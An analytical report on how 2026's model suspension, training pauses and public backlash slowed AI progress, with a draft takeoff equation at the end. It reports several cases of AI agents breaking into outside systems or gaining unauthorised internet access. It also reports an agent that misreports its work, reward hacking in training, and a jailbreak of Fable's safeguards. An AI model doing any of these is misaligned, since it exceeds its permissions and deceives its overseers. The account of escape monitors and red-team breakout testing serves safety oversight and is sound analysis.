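A model can also become unavailable after its release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners who work on cyber defence. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

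According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the American and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government issued the directive after learning of their report.

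Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

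The public went without Fable for 19 days. The order didn't stop Anthropic from offering its other models or training new ones. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that contained the whole suspension. If the suspension had cost it a tenth of its sales for those 19 days, it would have lost about $240 million, or about 2% of the quarter's roughly $11.6 billion. At the rate its revenue was growing, it would have made up a loss of that size in around two days.

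But the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it restricted internal as well as public access to Fable and Mythos 5. How much this slowed research depends on how many of those employees used either model in their research and how easily they could switch to an older one. Anthropic's statement gives no figures for either.

A longer suspension, or one that covered many models, would have cost much more. Anthropic warned that if the government applied the same standard to every company, recalling models over such minor weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Laboratories could then keep training for a while, but would eventually run short of money.

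### How a late release can still slow research

An ordinary delay loses a company fairly little revenue. Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's sales by 20%, and the company releases it six months late. OpenAI loses 10% of a year's revenue. On its forecasts for 2026, revenue covers about 44% of spending, so it would have to spend about 4.4% less unless investors made up the difference. If its compute normally triples every year, a cut of that size sets the company back by about two weeks, and a one-month delay would set it back by two or three days. The setback could be larger if investors took the delay as a sign of more serious problems.

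A company also learns less from a model that outsiders can't use. Anthropic learned of the weakness in Fable because Amazon's researchers had tried to break the model, and Anthropic then improved the safeguards. OpenAI builds some of its tests from difficult conversations that users have had with its models. Staff can supply some of this feedback, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits internal use with shaping the safeguards for release. But a few thousand employees will miss problems that millions of customers would find.

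Testing takes people away from other work too. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Outsiders can't tell how much research this displaced without knowing how large the original group was and what the new members had been doing. The hours spent attacking the safeguards seem less important. If they totaled 5,000, that would be five hours per person for a research staff of 1,000, and outsiders did some of the work.

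After the suspension, Anthropic promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers and to provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, but it didn't say how much compute. Testing had taken up staff and compute mainly before major launches, and under the new arrangement it could do so permanently.

A late release may slow competitors more than the company that delays. Laboratories often train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk relies on estimates by IFP that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. That alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, but distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly that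 much longer to learn from it.

Losing access to new American models would delay Chinese models, but it wouldn't necessarily delay the most capable model in the world. That would happen only if American laboratories felt less pressure from Chinese competitors and slowed down, and there is little evidence of this. If distillation saves Chinese laboratories six and a half months, losing access can't delay them by much more than that, apart from the loss of what they learn from American models in other ways.

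American companies are also trying to prevent distillation without delaying releases, by hiding their models' full reasoning and detecting attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data taken by 90% to 99%, though it expects people to find ways around the measures. If the measures keep working, delaying a release will deprive competitors of less data than it would without them. Competitors can still see much of what a coding agent does, because the agent often edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer.

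### Tests before internal use

Testing slows research most directly when a laboratory's own staff can't use a model until it passes. OpenAI now has such a rule. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes "blocking" alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use. OpenAI then restricts the model for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Work with Astra that didn't meet new security rules had to stop until it did. At the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

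These rules were partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI tightened them further once it suspected that Astra was at the Critical level. The system card doesn't give the length of the tests or the restricted period, so how much they slowed research is unknown. If a new model would let researchers get 20% more done, waiting a month for it would lose them about six days' worth of work at their old pace. The loss would be greater in a takeoff, when each new model might add much more than 20%.

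Testing a model before internal use costs less research time if it keeps out a model that isn't ready. Checking the work of an agent that sometimes misreports what it did, as GPT-6.1 Astra does, could use up much of the time the agent saved. An agent that broke into another company's systems could halt research for weeks. A good test before internal use could therefore speed up research on balance, though a slow test that passes nearly every model would mostly delay it.

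Government rules mostly leave this decision to the companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found that American and European rules from 2025 focus mainly on systems for outside users. In its newer framework, the Trump administration likewise asks companies to notify the federal government before they release a model to the public, according to 潘 in *OpenAI确认下一代模型Astra存在*, which relays a report by The Information. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access before broad release, with no condition on internal use.

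The Fable order applied inside a laboratory, but it was not a test Anthropic could have passed in advance. The government restricted access by nationality, and its letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. A company that could check nationality could comply with a similar order without suspending a model for everyone, but its foreign researchers would still lose access.

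OpenAI's internal tests are the clearest case of a safety check that researchers themselves have to wait for. The company wrote the policy that requires these tests and can change it, though so far it has tightened it. The more a new model would speed up research, the more progress each week of testing delays, so the pressure to shorten the tests will grow as models improve.

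## How much progress did the training pauses of 2026 cost?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then halted some of its training for two weeks, and halted more for 11 days in September after another incident. Anthropic also stopped part of its training that summer. OpenAI's two halts add up to 7% of a year. It probably lost less than 7% of a year's progress, because much of its research continued, but slow restarts and lasting restrictions could have made the loss larger.

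### What stopped, and when

| Company | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April, for about a month | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | Too many faulty tasks |
| OpenAI | Two weeks between mid-July and mid-August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face break-in and concern about Astra's hacking ability |
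| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised internet access |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer halts. Right after the break-in, the company stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. By 18 August, the two-week halt in reinforcement learning was over, but the largest run was still on hold, as were a "significant number" of other jobs that OpenAI had not yet moved to more secure systems. The company gave priority to safety and alignment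 research in the move.

The two-week pause must have started by 4 August. OpenAI held its largest run for at least 24 days if that run stopped at the same time, or for about six weeks if it stopped soon after the break-in. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued meanwhile.

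The September halt was shorter but broader, covering training and much other work on OpenAI's most capable models. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. The halt lasted 11 days if all the affected work stopped on the day of the incident, and slightly less if some of it stopped later.

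Anthropic's summer pause followed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, each of which is a task together with the simulated setting in which a model attempts it. During the pause, Anthropic built a monitor to detect escape attempts. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

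Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move began in early April, so it was not a response to the summer's incidents. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If all 150 engineers spent two to three months away, that diverted 25 to 38 years of engineering labour. The move mainly delayed new product features. Some researchers also moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would have affected capability progress more directly.

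The April freeze may have made up for some of the progress it delayed. Anthropic's staff had been producing training environments faster than they could check them. They stopped changing the environments in use for about a month, found problems in over 10% of them, and put the faulty ones back only after fixing them. Training on a broken task wastes compute and can teach a model to cheat. In February, Anthropic had already discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking.

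### How much time OpenAI could have lost

OpenAI's two halts lasted 14 and 11 days, or 25 in total. If the company made no progress at all on those days and then continued at its old speed, it would reach every later milestone 25 days late. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, it would be behind where it would have been by a factor of 1.17. Other assumptions give different losses:

| Assumption | Days lost | Share of a year |
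|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's progress continues during the halts | 12.5 | 3% |
| All progress stops during the halts | 25 | 7% |
| All progress stops, and each restart takes another week | 39 | 11% |
| All progress stops, and new restrictions slow the following year by 5% | 43 | 12% |

OpenAI's data on its own research suggest that a lot of work continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI linked the increase to wider use of Codex, its coding agent, and to more available compute, some of which may have come from the halted training runs. But the figure counts only people who were running experiments, so it would exclude researchers whose whole project was on hold.

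OpenAI's researchers also kept increasing their use of coding agents despite September's halt. The median researcher's daily use rose from about $600 in August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The halt may have lowered September's figure, which would exaggerate October's increase.

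The restart in October doesn't seem to have been very slow either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, as Infobae reports, seven weeks after training resumed. But much of the model's training may have happened before the halt.

Losses could still have been large for some projects. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If September's halt also stopped the largest run, that run was delayed by a total of five to eight weeks. When a company's next model depends on one large run, a delay to that run matters more than the average delay across all its research.

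The investigation itself cost little by comparison. Experts told Fortune that it probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. Even the higher figure is less than two hours of OpenAI's spending, based on forecasts of its revenue and cash burn in 2026.

The new restrictions may eventually slow progress more than the halts did. Monitoring already adds about 20% to the compute for the work it covers. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if the monitoring system detects a likely serious security violation and they can't show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If one false alarm a week stopped a training run for six hours, the run would lose 3.6% of its time, or 13 days a year, which is more than it would lose in a repeat of September's halt.

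Better security could also prevent future halts. If the restrictions prevented one 25-day stoppage every two years, they could slow progress by about 3% without causing a net delay.

### Do the pauses show up in measured progress?

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, a period that includes both halts. If OpenAI made no progress during the 25 days of the halts, its rate without them would have been about 17.3 points a year. A difference of less than one point a year would be hard to detect because scores jump whenever a new model comes out.

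Anthropic's progress seems to have accelerated much more. Four METR researchers studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. They had access to training compute data and to benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz quotes their estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

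Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic therefore still produced new models despite its summer pause, though the pause could have delayed some of them.

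A short pause would be hard to detect in an acceleration this large. Suppose Anthropic had lost 7% of the year, as OpenAI would have if its halts had stopped all progress. Without that loss, Anthropic's benchmark scores would have risen 2.04 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. Both figures are well within METR's confidence interval.

Because of the acceleration, each day of a pause now means more lost progress. At twice the old pace, a complete two-week halt loses as much progress as a four-week halt used to. A ban on using AI for research would lose less, because people could keep working without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain from 1x to 2x, a laboratory without AI help would still work at 1.2x, so a two-week ban would set it back by less than six days at its current pace.

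### What the critics dispute

METR's report is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

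Some critics also doubt that METR can be a strong check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Mother Jones notes that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone who receives a similar offer to step aside. It takes no money from AI companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreement and uncertainty but still believed that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled.

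METR gives two reasons why its figure could be too high, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. OpenAI published more of its data than Anthropic did and found a much smaller acceleration.

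Naam found that OpenAI's agents fell far behind forecasts on real work from June to October, a period that includes both pauses. The pauses took up at most 25 of those roughly 120 days. Even if all progress stopped on those days, a doubling that normally takes four months would have taken about five. Naam describes a much larger shortfall, so the pauses can't explain most of it.

Neither the index nor METR's investigation can isolate the effect of a pause. Benchmarks test finished models, so a training halt in August may not affect scores until months later. By then, the company will also have more chips, better algorithms and more help from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the same summer, so neither company's progress can show how fast the other would have moved without a pause. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, but the halts with known lengths were at OpenAI.

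Companies could better measure how much a pause slowed progress by comparing each training run's planned and actual completion dates and recording the reasons for any delay. Outside evaluators could check those records. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which might let them check its records.

### Promises to pause

A *triggered pause* is a halt that begins when an incident happens or a model crosses a danger threshold. Company policies mostly deal with thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't keep similar commitments.

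Anthropic's summer pause shows that a company can halt some training without a binding promise. But the pause was narrower than the halt Anthropic had once promised, because it affected only some of the company's training environments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework slowed the development of Astra. Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Reaching the framework's Critical level delayed Astra and restricted its release, but did not end its development.

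OpenAI can also change the thresholds. In August, it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company can tighten its rules as its models reach a threshold, or weaken them, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

Most of the halts in 2026 followed incidents rather than the crossing of a threshold. A forecaster who relied on written policies could have predicted some delay to Astra, but not OpenAI's two-week halt, its September halt or Anthropic's summer pause. Incidents don't reliably predict halts either. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it halted large parts of its training only twice. The number of separate incidents may be much smaller than 100, because one incident can affect many organisations.

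The length of a future pause will depend partly on how quickly a company can fix what went wrong. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing should mean giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. If AI doubles the speed of both capability research and security work, a four-week repair will take two weeks, and the company will lose as much progress as before. If security work speeds up less than capability research, companies will lose more progress in each pause and have a stronger incentive to restart before finishing the repair.

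## Can accidents and public opposition slow the whole field?

Companies chose most of the pauses of 2026 themselves, and those of known length lasted days or weeks. A government could stop every company at once, and for much longer. IFP suggests that rapid progress may continue only if risks are reduced, because AI-driven disruptions could provoke a political backlash and crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. If so, safety work that slightly delays a laboratory today could speed up the whole field by preventing a failure that would bring much heavier restrictions.

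The benefit depends on how likely such a restriction is and how long it would last:

average time saved = fall in the chance of a halt × length of the halt

If safety work cuts the chance of a year-long halt from 20% to 10%, it saves a tenth of a year on average, or about five weeks. If the work itself delays progress by less than that, it speeds up progress overall. Nobody knows the actual saving or delay for AI, but other industries give some idea of how long restrictions last after an accident.

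### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut until 1985. American utilities didn't order another reactor for about 30 years.

However, reactor orders had collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, but only 13 over the next four years. They later cancelled every order from 1974 onwards. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and reactors were becoming more expensive. *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, 2013) therefore argues that the accident gets too much of the blame.

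The costs of the reactors that utilities finished support both sides of the dispute. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, compares costs without interest. Among American reactors completed before the accident, those begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those begun in 1967. But the median reactor completed after the accident cost 2.8 times as much as the median reactor completed before it and took 2.2 times as long to build. New safety rules forced companies to redo work on half-built plants. Some of the increase was probably the earlier trend continuing, since the later group also included reactors begun as late as 1978.

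The accident therefore worsened the industry's existing decline and probably made it harder to revive. American reactors' output still grew, from about 255 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to 577 billion in 1990, because plants already under construction kept opening. If AI followed the same pattern, a ban on new data centres would have little effect on progress until companies had finished the ones they were building.

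### Cruise and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The state said the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion.

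Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, kept growing, from about 10,000 paid trips a week in May 2023 to 50,000 a year later and 250,000 by April 2025. Californian regulators let Waymo expand to Los Angeles five months after the Cruise accident. They had punished only Cruise, for its own car and conduct, and passengers could switch to another company.

Aviation recovered from much deadlier accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model, which stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, but global air traffic grew by about 4% that year and Airbus delivered a record number of aircraft. Airlines could fly other planes, and investigators had traced the crashes to a specific flight-control system that Boeing could redesign.

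Boeing itself took much longer to recover. The pandemic reduced its deliveries further in 2020. After a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, American regulators capped production of the model for almost two years.

An accident at one AI laboratory could likewise send customers and talent to its competitors. This is less likely if every laboratory has the same problem. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had broken into outside systems, so neither could present itself as the safe alternative as easily as Waymo could. Even so, the US government didn't suspend use of their models, as regulators had done with the 737 MAX.

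### Public opinion on the speed of AI

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. He also says four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

The second claim comes from a Gallup survey. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules for AI even if that meant slower progress. Gallup published the survey in 2025, so the answers can't be a reaction to the accidents of 2026. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people wanted or how much delay they would accept.

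The 67% is harder to trace. It fits the title of Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), but Pew's actual figure was 63%. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI several times, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an autumn survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. None of them found exactly 67%:

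| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 1% |
| YouGov | 25–27 July | 63% | 2% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 8% |

The figures also show little sign that the accidents changed people's minds. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in late September, after the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings from company leaders, as in February. Differences between the surveys could hide a small change. People who already held this view may also have come to care more about it, which the question didn't measure.

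People can want slower AI progress without wanting a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, and that most think the country must develop it faster than China does. For Politico, Public First asked people in six countries whether AI was already advanced enough and further development should pause. In each country, between 45% and 51% agreed, and between 31% and 40% preferred to continue. Among Donald Trump's 2024 voters, 44% favoured a pause and 40% didn't. A politician could find support in these polls for safety rules, but less for a long ban.

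### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Wiblin thinks AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House of Representatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). The issue ranked last of five, behind corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%.

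The poll combined AI and data centres into one issue, so it doesn't measure how many voters were worried about AI escaping human control. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities opposed having a data centre nearby, nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. Most Republicans were opposed too. Voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to object.

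A survey of 1,000 adults in August gives a better idea of their reasons. The researchers who ran it describe the results in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). They found that 65% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, and asked people to explain why in their own words:

| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage, such as draining water supplies | 28% |
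| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Safer models would not address complaints about noise, water or electricity bills. They might reassure some of the 13% who distrusted AI, one of whom wanted it "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment". But some of these people may have distrusted the companies for other reasons. The opposition also began before the accidents of 2026. AP's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) describes how electricity costs helped Democrats unseat two Republican utility regulators in Georgia in 2025.

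### Limits on data centres

Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that The Conversation counts as limits on data centres, although one of them, in Kansas, concerned battery storage. Maine adopted a 180-day moratorium. More than half of the local measures were in Ohio, where at least 14 municipalities passed bans or restrictions. In the small city of Trenton, 80% of voters supported a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. Utah's state Senate president had lost his Republican primary in June after championing an AI campus of up to nine gigawatts.

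Texas could matter much more to AI companies. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data-centre permits. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the campaign group Public Citizen found Texas was still issuing some, and that the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his policy a pause "in name only" and beat him after promising to halt approvals until the legislature passed protections.

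Even without a moratorium, companies couldn't build everything they have proposed in Texas, because they and other large users have asked for about 200 gigawatts of electricity and the Texas grid has never supplied more than about 85.5. A moratorium would therefore block many projects that would have failed anyway, but it could still delay the ones that had secured power.

These limits affect where and when companies can build, but not what they train on the chips they already have. Suppose a company's compute normally triples in a year, and local opposition delays a fifth of the new capacity by one year. After that first year, the company has 2.6 times its original compute instead of three times, which puts it about seven weeks behind. It would lose less time if it found other sites, and more if opposition spread each year to more of the places with enough power.

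Companies could also build abroad, but after the election Trump threatened to penalise American companies that did. If he followed through and more states restricted construction, the limits could become much harder to avoid.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a more sweeping bill that would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. The bill also demands protection for workers, privacy and civil rights, so a company couldn't end the ban just by making its models behave better. IFP objects that such bans would also take away computing that people could use to solve other problems.

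### Investigations and laws

Government action against AI companies themselves has so far been milder than the limits on their buildings. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the industry. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. An investigation takes up staff time and could lead to penalties, but doesn't by itself stop a company from training or releasing models.

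State laws also came before the accidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Publishing a framework takes much less time than waiting for an auditor's approval, so the enacted laws probably did little to slow developers' progress.

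At the federal level, Trump has opposed slowing AI because he doesn't want China to gain an advantage. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that his administration instead agreed to a voluntary accord with the major AI companies that calls for internal and external reviews. Reviews could delay a model if a company waited for them, but the accord cannot force it to wait. In the AP-NORC survey, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

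| Measure | What it affects | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans and the Texas permit pause | Building sites | Environment, quality of life and electricity costs, with some distrust of AI |
| Proposed national ban on data centres | Building sites, including upgrades | AI safety, jobs, privacy and the environment |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | No direct limit | AI safety |
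| State transparency laws | Safety policies and incident reports | AI safety |
| White House accord | Company reviews, voluntarily | AI safety |

The new Congress could go further. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them supported an AI bill, they would need only four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which takes 60 votes. He names three Republicans, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, who have already pushed for action. But overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

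Wiblin therefore expects Congress to start with measures that many Republicans already support, such as making companies protect their models from theft. It could also attach money for government testing to bills that a president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. In one of his examples, Congress would affect training directly by ordering companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Better security now would make such an order less disruptive, or perhaps unnecessary.

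Investors don't seem to expect severe limits soon, since they put more than $100 billion into Anthropic in the same month as the elections. They may have underestimated the risk of a halt, but public hostility in polls had not stopped them from funding new chips.

### The November outages

Two weeks after the elections, a series of failures gave the country a taste of what a serious AI accident might look like. Email stopped working, airlines grounded their flights and bank payments stalled, and many people suspected an attack. The explanations were more ordinary, according to the affected organisations and press reports:

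| Organisation | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 11 or 12 November | A software fault dating from the summer, extra traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | A faulty router in Arkansas |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| National Security Agency | 17 November | A failure during routine maintenance |

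WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) gives most of these explanations. The router explanation comes from a Guardian report summarised in *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026). UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) adds that Microsoft found no evidence of a cyberattack or of AI involvement. Hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but officials said the outages were unconnected.

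AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI find software flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, and hurried repairs can break things. Senator Mark Warner blamed this pressure in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), and the director of national intelligence also attributed the outages to organisations patching old systems. This theory doesn't fit the two largest failures very well, because Microsoft's fault had been in its software since July and a broken router can explain the other failure without AI. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

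If hurried patching did cause some of the outages, safety work would be partly to blame, because finding flaws before criminals do is a defensive use of AI. A laboratory could reduce the risk by giving software companies more time to repair flaws before it released a model that could find them.

The outages led to panic buying of generators and calls for an investigation, but not to an immediate change in AI policy. Trump told reporters, "It's fine." The science magazine Nautilus noted shortly afterward that the American and Chinese governments were still refusing to slow AI through regulation.

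The same article describes a proposal that would affect training far more than any limit on building sites. More than two dozen researchers suggested that, for perhaps ten years, chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones. One of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, thinks political will may be the hardest part, but that attitudes could change quickly if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure. The November outages caused that kind of disruption on a small scale, but they didn't properly test his prediction because officials quickly ruled out an attack.

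### Which failures lead to lasting limits?

Restrictions after an accident seem to end soonest when investigators can identify a fault and the company can fix it. Boeing redesigned the 737 MAX's flight-control system and got the plane back into service. In AI, the government order that took Claude Fable 5 offline ended in less than three weeks, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. Cruise might also have recovered if it had only needed to fix its cars, but California accused it of misleading regulators, and it lost their trust.

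Limits have lasted longer when a technology kept imposing expenses or other burdens on people. Reactors were already becoming too expensive before Three Mile Island, and the new rules made each one more expensive. Data centres use land, water and electricity for as long as they operate. Local officials can block them one at a time, so opponents don't need to prove that AI is dangerous or persuade Congress to act. AI companies could probably do more to avoid this opposition by paying for their own power supplies than by improving alignment.

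The case for safety work as protection against a backlash therefore depends mainly on accidents much worse than those of 2026. Cutting the chance of another 19-day suspension by ten percentage points avoids only about two days of delay on average. The same cut would avoid two months if the risk were a 20-month grounding of every laboratory, and a year if it were a ten-year ban on training chips. Wiblin expects that voters and politicians, who have so far tried to avoid interfering with AI companies, would want to interfere after a severe enough accident. Industries with many suppliers have usually escaped such collective punishment, but their products didn't share a fault that no supplier knew how to fix.

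## How can safety work be written into a takeoff model?

A forecaster can treat safety work as a loss of resources, a wait between models, an occasional pause, or something AI research needs to go faster. Depending on the choice, the same work could delay a takeoff by weeks, prevent runaway growth, or speed the takeoff up. One simple equation can show each case. The numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

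### An equation for runaway growth

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much AI labour a laboratory gets out of a given number of chips. If AI does all the research, better software also means more research:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+e)

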